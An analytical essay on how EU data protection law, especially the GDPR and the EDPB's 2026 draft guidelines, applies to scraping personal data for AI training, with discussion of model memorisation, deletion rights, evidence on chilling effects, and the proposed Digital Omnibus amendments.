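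The EU's Court of Justice has since clarified what counts as identifiable. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU agency for failing banks had passed coded comments to a consultancy that did not have the commenters' names. The ruling supports what the law firm Sidley calls a "relative" approach in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But the agency also had a duty to tell people who would receive their data, and the court judged that duty from the agency's own position when it collected the data. The agency could not avoid the duty on the grounds that the recipient was unable to identify anyone.

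The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply this approach widely. They also cite *OC v Commission*, in which the court assessed a press release from the perspective of investigative journalists because such journalists were among its intended readers. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a model's parameters would have to consider skilled attackers as well as ordinary users.

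The relative approach may help AI developers less than it helps the holders of coded records. The consultancy had no key that connected codes to names. The Swiss law firm VISCHER argues in *Language models with and without personal data* that the prompt is the key to a language model, and that whether someone is likely to use it depends on the application. Anyone who knows Ruth's name can type it in, so a company that downloads a model may be as able to identify her as its developer is.

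The draft guidelines' approach to models is also close to Bun and colleagues' position on the smoker Mr S. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that an inference counts against anonymity only if it relies on the person's own data. A regulator can check this by making the comparison used in differential privacy, between a model trained with the person's records and one trained without them. An address guessed from a common naming pattern would be the same in both cases, so it would not count against anonymity, but a memorised telephone number would.

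### What this means for deletion

On either view, Ruth can ask a developer to delete her page from a training dataset, subject to the usual conditions in the GDPR. Hamburg also accepts claims about a system's inputs and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. The views differ on the model's parameters. For Hamburg, she has no claim over them, and the developer can keep using the model as it is. Under the EDPB's opinion, the GDPR does not apply to the parameters if the model is anonymous, but otherwise her right to deletion can cover them, and the developer may have to retrain the model or try to remove her data in some other way.

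Hamburg's view fits Holmen's complaint fairly well, because the false answer is what harmed him. The view is weakest when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Ruth could ask one company to block her number in its chatbot, but anyone who had downloaded the parameters could run the model without the block.

The EDPB's view gives people more on paper, but the evidence for an individual claim is hard to get. Brännvall and colleagues imagine a company that tests its model before release and finds no significant leakage across the training data. One person later withdraws consent and asks for her data to be deleted. The test averaged over many records, so it shows very little about hers. If the company has since deleted the training data, which is good practice, nobody can repeat the comparison with and without her records, and her claim becomes harder to assess. Brännvall and colleagues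 want regulators to require developers to state the smallest leak that a test could have detected. A test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand, for instance, could easily miss a handful of people whose data does leak.

### How much of the harm depends on memorisation?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to verbatim memorisation. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 48.4% concerned leaks of training data, while less than 8% concerned inference, leaks through AI agents and combining public facts. Counting papers doesn't show where the harm is. Their example is more persuasive. ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, and such details are often the answers to security questions for resetting passwords.

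For most people, exact memorisation is probably a small part of the total harm. To extract Ruth's number as Subramani and colleagues did, an attacker would need the text just before it. If the page is still online, a search agent can read the number there. A copy of the training dataset keeps the whole page, while the model probably reproduces few details from it, if any.

Memorisation matters more when the original source is gone. If Ruth takes her page down and no archive has a copy, a published model could be the last place where a stranger can find her number. The risk is also higher when a company trains a model further on its users' private chats. Mireshghallah and Li consider this a real danger because such datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times.

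Models also retain more than exact strings. A model can recognise an author's prose without repeating a sentence from its training data, so a developer could remove every memorised telephone number without removing this ability.

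## Does mass collection make people say less?

The harms described so far affect people whose words or pictures are already online, but mass collection might also change what people post. Suppose Ruth Hallam had read that software can link a forum nickname to a real name, and decided not to ask how to keep rowing during treatment for Crohn's disease. Nobody would have exposed her, but she and the other patients who might have read the replies would have gone without an answer.

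Lawyers and social scientists use the term "chilling effect" for when people refrain from lawful speech or searching because they expect someone to watch them or expect to suffer for it. The EDPB lists self-censorship among the possible effects of large-scale scraping. There is decent evidence that news about surveillance makes people a little more cautious, but hardly any about scraping.

### From collection to silence

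The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American free-speech law. *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (Bedi, 2021) traces it to a 1952 Supreme Court case about Oklahoma's demand that state employees swear they had not recently belonged to a "subversive" organisation. One justice worried that teachers would start avoiding harmless organisations as well. In the legal sense, a chilling effect occurs when a rule against one thing also deters people from things it permits, usually because they can't tell what the rule covers.

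Scraping comes with no rule against speaking, so any effect has to work through what people know and fear. Adapted to scraping, the framework that Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) use in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* has four steps:

1. An organisation collects what people post or search for.
2. People become aware of this, through the news or through experiences such as an oddly well-aimed advertisement.
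3. They feel watched, and worry about what an employer, a government or a stranger might do with the record.
4. They avoid something lawful that they would otherwise have done.

Unlike the other harms, the chilling effect depends on people believing that their data is being collected. A stalker can use a file that its subject has never heard of, but scraping doesn't make people say less if they don't know about it. People can also say less because of collection that isn't happening, much as inmates in Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design, behave because they can't tell whether a guard is watching. Telling people about scraping, which privacy law often requires, could therefore cause the chilling effect.

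Psychologists have had an explanation for the last two steps since at least 1975, when White and Zimbardo argued that surveillance singles people out and that people in threatening surroundings try to blend in. On this view, people being watched may keep talking but say safer things. In the "spiral of silence", a similar idea, people hide opinions they believe to be unpopular because they fear disapproval from friends and neighbours, whether or not anything is recorded.

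People also post less for reasons unrelated to feeling watched. A photographer may stop uploading to avoid giving free material to a company whose product competes with hers. A programmer may stop asking questions on the forum Stack Overflow because a chatbot answers faster. Both decisions shrink the public web, and researchers can't distinguish them from fear just by counting posts. Some restraint is also sensible, such as removing a home address from an email signature. Festic and colleagues accept that disclosing less may be a considered response to risk, and they want future research to separate that from chilling.

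### After the Snowden leaks

The best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitored the internet, and researchers could compare what people looked up before and after the revelations.

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorist groups, their techniques and similar subjects, which together had more than 81 million page views. According to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, traffic to these articles fell by nearly 30% once the monitoring became widely known, and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive. Penney notes that the heads of Wikipedia and its parent foundation gave a chilling effect on the encyclopedia as a reason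 for suing the NSA in 2015.

The page views record real behaviour, and they fell more steeply for sensitive topics, as would be expected if readers were afraid. But a before-and-after comparison is reliable only if traffic would otherwise have followed its earlier trend, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing, for example, took place two months before the leaks and could have inflated the "before" figures. The counts also don't show who stayed away or why.

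Marthews and Tucker (2017) analysed 523,340 observations of Google search data from 41 countries. According to Festic and colleagues' summary, searches fell significantly for personally sensitive terms and for terms that might get someone into trouble with a government. The study also tracked neutral terms, which would have revealed a general decline in searching. Some of the missing searches may have moved to other search engines. Rosso and colleagues found that use of DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track people, rose sharply from the same month. DuckDuckGo was tiny compared with Google, so switching probably explains little of the decline, but people who switch have reacted to surveillance without giving up any searches.

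Other real-world tests found less of an effect. Maaß and colleagues compared more than seven million comments on ten Facebook pages from before and after Germany began requiring social networks to remove illegal hate speech. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but people did not write fewer comments or change their tone. In Hong Kong, Mak and colleagues followed 504 people across the introduction of the national security law and found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, which led them to manage their privacy more carefully, and this was associated with more political engagement. Fear evidently doesn't always make people say less, even under laws that threaten speech more directly than scraping does.

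### A randomised test in Switzerland

Festic and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on everyday internet use. In September and October 2023, they sent a panel of German-speaking Swiss internet users a notification and a short news article every three days, 19 times in all. The articles covered sensitive subjects such as online dating and health apps. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of receiving a version that mentioned data surveillance and otherwise received one that did not. On abortion, for instance, the plain version reported new bans in US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear of how others might use the data.

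Participants believed the study was about reading news online. The analysis covers the 827 who answered at least 12 of the prompts, a group that matched the online population in age, gender and education. Each person saw both versions over the six weeks, so the researchers could compare people with themselves.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Effect within the same person | Always exposed compared with never exposed, across people |
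|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Stated comfort with posting about the topic, from 1 to 5 | −0.17 points | −0.42 points (p = 0.11) |
| Searching | Said they were comfortable searching, and pasted in a link they found | Odds ratio 0.87 | −19 percentage points (p = 0.03) |
| Disclosing | Answered a personal question, or said they were uncomfortable answering online | Odds ratio 0.77 | −3 percentage points (p = 0.39) |

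With an odds ratio of 0.87, someone who had an even chance of searching after reading the plain article would have about a 47% chance after reading the surveillance version. For disclosing, an even chance would fall to about 44%. The effect on opinions is less than half the 0.36-point difference between men and women. All three within-person effects are statistically significant but small, as Festic and colleagues say themselves.

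Reactions to the surveillance version varied. The model's estimates for individuals range from a drop of about 0.5 points in comfort with sharing opinions to a rise of 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one person in six became more willing to share an opinion. Festic and colleagues call this a "warming effect" and suggest that some people push back when they sense a threat to their freedom.

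The estimates in the last column are too imprecise to show that repeated exposure does little. Most participants happened to get the surveillance version between about 11 and 15 times, so there were hardly any lightly exposed people to compare with heavily exposed ones. For opinions, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of 0.1, and the within-person effect is well within that range. Participants also became more comfortable sharing opinions over the six weeks, by about 0.23 points in total, even as they felt increasingly watched, possibly because they got used to the study.

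The third step of the chain is puzzling because the surveillance version raised people's sense of being watched by others by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, yet lowered their comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17. If feeling watched caused the discomfort, one might expect the feeling to change at least as much. The questions may have measured the feeling poorly. The articles may also have differed in more than the mention of surveillance. A story about women deleting their apps also shows frightened people protecting themselves, and readers might become more guarded by following their example. The experiment shows that such stories make people less comfortable sharing opinions, but the reason is less clear.

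Festic and colleagues dropped two of the 19 topics, the grooming of children online and household electricity use, from the analysis because articles on them did not make participants feel more watched. This is defensible, since they did not choose topics by the outcomes, but it biases the test towards articles that did make people feel watched.

Festic and colleagues also held focus groups with 33 of the participants. They had planned to include a group whom the articles had not affected, but by their rough measure there were no such people. All the focus group participants described adjusting what they do online, and some thought they held back more in daily life than in the study, because they trusted the university. The researchers conclude that the experiment probably understates the effect. However, they had shown people their own results before discussing them, which made it easy to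 agree. In an earlier Swiss survey, between 20% and 45% of respondents reported holding back, depending on the activity, but nothing in the experiment suggests that such self-reports are accurate.

Women, older people and those with less education were less comfortable with searching and giving opinions overall. The surveillance articles did not clearly affect them more than anyone else, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that mass collection is widening the gap in who speaks online.

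### What people do when their work trains AI

Unlike these studies, *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) examined how people react when a developer trains a model on their work. Christian Peukert and colleagues, who revised the paper in 2025 as *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, studied Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free. In 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 of those pictures as a dataset for training commercial AI systems. Until then, the photographers with work in the dataset had behaved like those without.

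Afterwards, the photographers in the dataset uploaded 37% to 40% fewer pictures than those outside it. They were also more likely to leave the site, but by less than one percentage point. The revised paper gives different deletion rates in its text and its table, so the fall in uploads is safer to cite.

Most of the study's details suggest that photographers had a commercial motive, having realised that their work was worth money to someone else. The size of that fall is therefore not proof of a chilling effect. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* explains that professional photographers reacted more strongly than casual ones, as did those with more pictures in the dataset. The reaction grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a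 paid service that rules out AI training.

Many of the same photographers also had Instagram accounts, and their activity there did not change noticeably, so they had neither moved their uploads to Instagram nor retreated from public view. Someone afraid of exposure would have had reason to post less on both sites. However, the researchers did not ask the photographers for their reasons, and a few may have worried about people in their pictures. The study also involves no scraping, because Unsplash itself released the dataset.

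Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool used the ultimatum game to test in the laboratory how awareness of AI training affects behaviour. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so turning down a low offer costs money. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), they reported that across five studies people changed how they played to instil habits in an AI system. Kool says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the new behaviour continued after it was no longer needed, though the team had not asked participants what they were trying to achieve.

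In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) looked at how much people had to know about AI training for it to change their behaviour. Some participants could agree to let their choices train an AI system, and could read how the system would use those choices. Most agreed without reading anything, and they played like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information refused more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on a detailed explanation as on a brief one, and both changed their behaviour by about the same amount.

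Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure changes behaviour only when people engage with it. But participants chose whether to read the disclosure, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. The game is also weak evidence about silence, because nothing private was at stake and refusing a bad offer is closer to speaking up than to keeping quiet. The experiments are more useful for the second step of the chain. If forum users resemble these players, most won't read a notice about AI training, and any chilling effect will be limited to the minority who do.

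Neither X nor Reddit offers a clean test of whether AI training makes people post less. X changed its terms in November 2024 to cover AI training on users' posts, just after a US presidential election and while many people were leaving over the politics of its owner, Elon Musk. Reddit began licensing its posts to AI developers in early 2024, within a year of a mass protest over what it charged outside apps. A drop in posting on either site could have several causes, and no published study appears to have separated worry about AI training from the rest. The nearest evidence from X is a survey of 484 Turkish users, cited by Festic and colleagues. Users who believed the government was watching were less willing to give their opinions, but the survey cannot show whether the belief or the reluctance came first.

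### Is the chilling effect a myth?

Bedi argues that courts have relied on the chilling effect for about 70 years with very little evidence that it exists. Most studies ask people what they would do under some restriction, and people are bad at predicting this or like to present themselves in a certain way. In one of Penney's later surveys, respondents overwhelmingly said that hypothetical rules and threats would make them more careful. Bedi thinks a proper test has to impose a real restriction and examine what people then write, including whether they change their wording or say nothing.

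In Bedi's own experiment, paid online workers were asked to write an extremely negative review of a restaurant they had visited. One group wrote freely. Another had a list of banned words, such as "putrid" and "vile", and a third had a broad ban on foul, racially charged or offensive language. Anyone who broke the rules would lose their $2 fee. Bedi chose bans that nothing written in a pilot test would have broken, so any difference between the groups would mean that people were avoiding more language than the rules required.

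Writers under the broad ban used the most positive words, and those with no ban used the fewest. All three groups used the same number of negative words, and other people found the three sets of reviews equally persuasive. Bedi concludes that the chilling effect is real but changes tone rather than substance, and that it may make debate more civil.

The word "myth" overstates this result, which the design partly produced. The instructions asked everyone for a harsh review, and participants who preferred to stay silent would have forfeited the fee, so the experiment could detect softer wording but not a decision to say nothing. It also tested rules about language. A restaurant customer risks little by complaining, whereas someone who writes about an illness may fear how an insurer will use that information in five years.

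Bedi's standard is still a good one, and the studies meet it to different degrees.

| Study | Behaviour or feelings? | Does it examine what people say? | What might have changed people's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penney | Behaviour (page views) | No, only what they read | News of state surveillance |
| Marthews and Tucker | Behaviour (searches) | No, only what they look up | News of state surveillance |
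| Festic and colleagues | Feelings about opinions; some behaviour in searching and disclosing | No | Articles about data surveillance |
| Peukert and colleagues | Behaviour (uploads) | Yes, the variety of pictures | The release of their work for AI training |
| Treiman and colleagues | Behaviour (choices in a game) | No | Reading about AI training |
| Bedi | Behaviour (written reviews) | Yes, wording and persuasiveness | Rules against certain language |

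Penney's Wikipedia study and the Google search study don't rely on self-reports, but they measure reading and searching rather than speech, and neither could randomly assign people to hear about the NSA. Festic and colleagues did randomise, but their clearest result is about opinions, the kind of stated attitude that Bedi distrusts. Their other two measures are less open to this objection because participants had to paste in a link or answer a personal question, though they did so only for researchers they trusted.

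None of the six studies isolates fear of scraping. The studies of fear concern surveillance in general, often by governments that can arrest people, while the studies of AI training involve money or fairness. Inferring from one group to the other is reasonable but unproven. Scraping might frighten people less than NSA surveillance did, because a model's developer usually has no interest in any particular person. It could also frighten them more as they learn that an AI agent can put names to pseudonymous posts for a few dollars.

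Bedi's point about wording also matters for measurement, because a count of posts would miss changes in what the posts say. Ruth could leave out that she is the club's treasurer without making her question less useful to other patients. If she also left out her diagnosis, the question would still count as one post but would be of little use to them. Of these studies, only the one on Unsplash measured a loss of variety in what people shared publicly. Peukert and colleagues estimate that the dataset's release made new pictures about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive over three years, probably because of contributors' commercial concerns.

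## Is scraping personal data for AI lawful in Europe?

Scraping personal data for AI can be lawful in Europe, but few large scrapes clearly meet the conditions. The EU's AI Act bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build face recognition databases. Other scraping of personal data for AI training comes under the GDPR, which does not mention scraping, so companies and regulators have to apply its general rules.

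The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026 are the most detailed attempt to do so. They cover private organisations that scrape the web for generative AI or train on a dataset someone else scraped. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the text may still change. Guidelines are not law, but the national regulators who enforce the GDPR sit on the board and generally follow what it adopts.

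### Why public data still needs a legal basis

Under the GDPR, publicly available information can still be personal data. A person's name in a rowing club newsletter is one example. A company that extracts or stores that name is processing personal data and needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6.

Consent is the best-known legal basis, but the EDPB thinks it would "most probably" not be available, since scrapers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they copy. People do not consent to AI training by posting on an open page, or because a website fails to forbid crawlers. Other bases, such as a contract with the person or a legal duty, rarely fit a private AI developer. That leaves legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent if the processing is necessary for that interest and people's rights do not outweigh the interest.

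A developer that relies on legitimate interest doesn't need Ruth's consent to use her page. Instead, it weighs its own interests against those of everyone in the dataset and defends its reasoning if a regulator asks. Judging the whole dataset could in principle protect people better than individual consent, because one person's refusal achieves little when other people's data reveals the same facts. But the company that makes this judgement first is also the one that gains most from a favourable answer.

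### The three-part test

Under Article 6(1)(f), a developer has to show that:

1. it or a third party is pursuing a legitimate interest;
2. it needs to process the personal data for that purpose;
3. the interests and fundamental rights of the data subjects do not override that interest.

The first condition is easy to meet. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 lists building a chatbot, detecting fraud and improving the detection of security threats as possible examples. A company that cannot yet say how people will use its general-purpose model may instead describe why it is developing the model, including whether the aim is commercial or scientific.

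This latitude also makes it easier to show that scraping is necessary. The developer must consider whether a less intrusive method would work equally well, such as narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data or synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones). A firm building an assistant for plumbers would struggle to justify copying health forums, but one building a general-purpose model can argue that it needs nearly everything. The board still warns that narrowing the collection criteria "may be crucial".

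Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), listed on its website as *Unlawful by design*, argues that mass scraping is a design choice because developers could instead build smaller, specialised models from local or industry data. This is a good argument against a company that could achieve its purpose with a small model. But Amnesty also writes that most large commercial systems "cannot function without web scraping", which is close to what their developers would have to prove.

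The third condition, the balancing test, is the hardest to meet. The EDPB considers how sensitive the data is, how many people it covers, whether any of them are children, and how indiscriminately scrapers collect it. It also considers people's loss of control over what they published, which is hard to reverse because developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

The developer also has to consider the chilling effect. The board links it to re-identification, since people who meant to write anonymously may hold back if a model, particularly one with web search, could identify them. But the developer has to consider how likely each consequence is, too. The experiments so far found small reactions to news about surveillance and did not isolate the effect of scraping, so a developer could fairly argue that this factor deserves only modest weight.

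People's reasonable expectations also matter, and the board contrasts two platforms. The first is open to everyone, has no rule against scraping and tells users that others may scrape their posts, so they can expect AI developers to do so. The second uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) and states that it does not allow AI training on users' data. Its users cannot expect a developer to scrape their posts for that purpose. Most websites probably fall between the two. Expectations are even harder to judge for older data, such as the CommonPool résumés that predate today's image generators.

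### One developer who fails and one who passes

Two further examples in the guidelines give the result of the balancing test. In one, an organisation collects publicly available voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator. It takes no extra steps to protect the recordings or limit malicious use of the tool, and it cannot rely on legitimate interest.

The other developer, which is building a text generator, generally passes. It uses only freely accessible sources in which the data subjects have "manifestly made the content public" themselves, and it uses copyrighted material only if the rights holder has not objected to data mining. It also takes steps against memorisation, restricts harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources.

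The requirement that people published the content themselves is much stricter than it looks. A résumé can include a referee's telephone number, and a wedding photographer's advertisement can show guests, even though the referee and the guests didn't upload them. A developer who applied the requirement literally would have to know who posted each page and exclude pages that mention anyone else. No dataset built from Common Crawl comes close to doing this. The example therefore shows that a lawful scrape is possible, but we can infer little from it about the scrapes companies actually run.

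Safeguards can tip the balance of interests in favour of a developer who would otherwise lose, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Yet the board's list of possible safeguards includes deleting unnecessary data and excluding intrusive websites, which a developer arguably has to do anyway. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the legal blog Privacy World, argues that there is a wider gap between the difficulties the board admits and the duties it still imposes.

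One suggested safeguard is close to the American idea of practical obscurity. The board proposes leaving out data from directories where anyone can look up one person's address, but where the people listed cannot reasonably be aware that scrapers can access their details. It also proposes leaving out anything behind a login.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board said that training a model unlawfully on personal data may also affect whether it is lawful to use the model later, unless the model is anonymous. The board expects a company that adopts another developer's model to make appropriate checks on how that developer trained it.

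### Telling people and collecting less

A company that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell that person. Article 14 of the GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says companies should not routinely rely on the exception unless they are doing archiving, research or statistical work, but its own examples allow it for some large scrapes. In those examples, a developer that collects twenty years of social media and forum pages without direct identifiers does not have to contact everyone, while one that takes two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names and email addresses, must tell each of them.

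Scraping more people's data weakens the developer's case in the balancing test, because it intrudes on more lives, but it also helps to excuse the developer from notifying each person.

Every developer must at least publish a notice that explains what it collects and why, names its sources as fully as it can, and describes its crawler. The board also recommends a searchable list of the scraped web addresses and collection dates. That would let Ruth check whether her club's newsletter was in the dataset, which she usually cannot do now.

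Even if Ruth found herself there, she could object under Article 21 only for reasons connected with her particular situation. The board suggests a broader right that people could use before any scraping begins, perhaps through an opt-out list. To join one, they would have to give the developer information that identifies them on the sites concerned, which for Ruth means the forum nickname that keeps her diagnosis private.

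The principle of data minimisation allows a training set of any size, but the developer may not take personal data that it doesn't need. Before scraping, it should set precise criteria for what to collect, filter out categories such as bank and location data, and avoid sites used mainly by minors. Afterwards, it should remove items with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers. This takes little effort, but it doesn't remove names, which have no fixed format.

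Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, a developer that expects its model to produce personal data has to consider the accuracy of those outputs as well as of the scraped pages. The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen shows why checking the pages cannot replace checking the outputs.

### When a website says no

The draft tells developers to exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or similar measures. Wouter Seinen of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks this gives more certainty to platforms that want to stop AI training on their users' content.

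The scraping company Zyte objects to relying on signals such as robots.txt. In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, published in August 2026, it points out that robots.txt is meant to manage automated traffic and cannot distinguish personal data from other data. The platform sets the signal, so it may refuse scraping on behalf of a user who wants the widest possible audience. Zyte concludes that, under the guidelines, the signal would be "close to decisive" in judging whether a scrape is lawful.

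This is partly right. In the balancing test, the signal matters mainly if users know about it, because the board is concerned with what they expected. Few users look at a robots.txt file. But the instruction on data minimisation applies whatever users knew or wanted. Still, users lose little when a developer respects a refusal, because their posts remain public. The wedding guest loses more when the site has not objected, because the developer can't infer her wishes from the hosting company's silence.

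Zyte also warns of "accidental monopolies". These would likely arise because a large platform could forbid outsiders to scrape while training on its own users' posts, which the guidelines do not cover. Amnesty quotes Mark Zuckerberg's estimate that the public images and videos on Meta's services exceed the Common Crawl dataset. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the advantage it describes is real. Regulators could reduce this advantage by applying equally strict rules to a platform's use of its own data, without giving others access to the posts.

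### Sensitive data and the search-engine ruling

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. One exception covers facts that people have manifestly made public about themselves, but it would not cover a friend's post about someone's illness. Developers cannot reliably tell these cases apart, and any large scrape will contain both. On a strict reading, that would make most large scrapes unlawful.

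The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines, whose operators also copy pages without knowing which contain sensitive facts. The court refused to exempt operators from the prohibition on processing sensitive data, but held that it applies to them within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, an operator's duty arises when its search engine lists a page in the results for someone's name and that person asks the operator to check it.

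The board thinks the same reasoning may help a scraper, if four conditions hold:

1. The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
2. The sensitive data is incidental and residual, meaning that the developer did not want it and took measures to keep it out.
3. The developer could not easily have assessed beforehand whether, and to what extent, the scrape would include such data, and so could not prevent its collection.
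4. The developer does what it can to prevent the data from spreading.

The last condition requires the developer to filter data before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, delete more when somebody makes a plausible request, test the model against extraction attacks, and filter and keep monitoring the model's outputs. If machine unlearning ever becomes reliable, the board may expect that too.

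The first condition is the weakest part of the argument. A search engine points to a page that still exists, and can stop listing it when someone complains. A developer may be unable to remove what a model has learned, and can then only try to block the output. A search engine also helps people find the source, whereas a chatbot may state the fact without giving a source. The board says the ruling applies only to similar processing in similar circumstances, but does not explain which similarities are enough. If a court rejected the comparison, the collection of the data would lack a legal exception, even if the developer filtered the model's output.

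"Residual" data can also be plentiful. The CommonPool audit found 142 items on named people's sensitive traits, which suggests about 142,000 in the full dataset. Filters could catch some of this data, but they would also remove harmless material. In the Japanese study, deleting every text that one small model flagged would have removed 2.8% of the collection. Most of that text was harmless, but the loss would be tolerable. The more broadly a regulator interprets a developer's "capabilities", the more such deletion looks like a duty.

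### Can the test weigh collective harm?

The balancing test weighs the interests of "the controller or a third party" against those of "the data subject". A developer can therefore count the benefits to its users and perhaps to society at large, but the opposing interests are limited to those of people whose data it processes.

In Viljoen's tattoo example, Ben is not a data subject of the training if no picture of him is in the training set. He becomes one when the police photograph him, and could then challenge what they do with the image. By then the developer has already decided whether to train on the tattoo pictures, without having to consider him. The balance also leaves out the patients who would have read the answers to the question Ruth never asked.

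The test can take more account of harm to people whose data is in the dataset. The EDPB lists large-scale collection, the number of data subjects and the chilling effect as reasons for concern, and it suggests leaving out material that could endanger "groups of persons". It also recognises that a model may infer facts about one person from data about others, but none of its suggested safeguards is aimed at inferences about people who are absent from the data.

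The guidelines also do not specify how to add up many small harms. Suppose a scrape of ten million people's posts is worth €15 million to a developer and its users, and each person loses privacy they would value at €2. The benefit is far greater than any one person's loss, but less than the total loss of €20 million. Fundamental rights do not have prices like this, but the choice between the two comparisons still matters. The board's emphasis on the number of people favours using the total, though it never says so outright.

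Even a careful total covers only one controller's processing. If ten developers scrape the same forum, each assesses only its own processing and may find that it adds little to what the other nine have done, much like the sellers in Acemoglu and colleagues' market model.

The GDPR's rules on impact assessments are somewhat broader than its balancing test. A company must carry out an assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for "natural persons", which could include people whose data it does not process. But where the same article lists what the assessment must contain, it refers to risks to data subjects. A regulator could therefore encourage developers to consider outsiders, but the balancing test gives it a weak basis for requiring them to.

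### Critics who want a firmer no

EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, urged the EDPB in October 2026 to state more firmly when scraping for AI training is illegal, "which is nearly always". Its strongest objection is that the guidelines leave out data brokers that scrape for resale and do not intend to train models themselves. That wording also seems to exclude Common Crawl, although it supplies so much training data. The GDPR still applies to these organisations, and a developer that reuses their data needs its own legal basis. But precise criteria work best when set before the data is collected, and the organisations collecting it would have no tailored guidance on how to set them.

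Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, is mainly worried that legislators will weaken existing law, rather than that it already permits too much. Korff (2024) responded to the board's general guidance on legitimate interest with a note on sensitive data and AI. According to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), his October 2026 paper finds that the GDPR, as the courts interpret it, already strictly limits automated decisions. He objects to exceptions in the AI Act, including those that loosen the rules on sensitive data, and to attempts to narrow the definition of personal data.

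Amnesty International goes furthest, calling on states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful scraping. Its press release *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) defines such scraping as the bulk and mass collection of training data through the web. Under this definition, scale alone is enough to make scraping unlawful, so much of what a balancing test would examine is decided in advance. Amnesty bases its case on international human rights law, so a finding that scraping is lawful under the GDPR would not necessarily rebut it. The prohibition would also apply to a developer that scraped in bulk but removed nearly all the personal data.

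### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One of them, Article 88c, would write legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR. The member states first resisted, and a draft from 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that the idea returned in a draft of 21 May. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026), with the article now called 88bis.

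This is not yet law, so in December 2026 developers still have to satisfy the existing GDPR. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and only then can the two institutions negotiate a final text with the Commission. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the Parliament. In October, the positions of the Parliament's camps still differed widely, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The part of the package already in force postpones deadlines in the AI Act.

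Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives a detailed account of the Council's text, which would change the law as follows.

| Question | GDPR today | Council position |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer rely on legitimate interest? | Yes, if it passes the three-part test | Yes, and the GDPR would say so expressly for AI |
| When can people object? | When the company relies on legitimate interest or a public task | For any AI processing, whatever its legal basis |
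| What about sensitive data collected by accident? | Perhaps tolerable, if the EDPB's comparison with search engines holds | Allowed if incidental and residual. The developer must delete what it finds or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
| Is pseudonymised data personal? | It depends on whether the holder can identify people, under recent court rulings | The same approach would become a written rule |

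Critics and supporters disagree most about the first row. noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) argues that the article would make AI processing automatically lawful and let commercial interests generally override people's rights. Cornelißen argues that the balancing test would remain because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains it. That reading fits the reported wording better. But even under the same test, a regulator may find it harder to rule against a developer once the legislature has named AI development as a legitimate interest.

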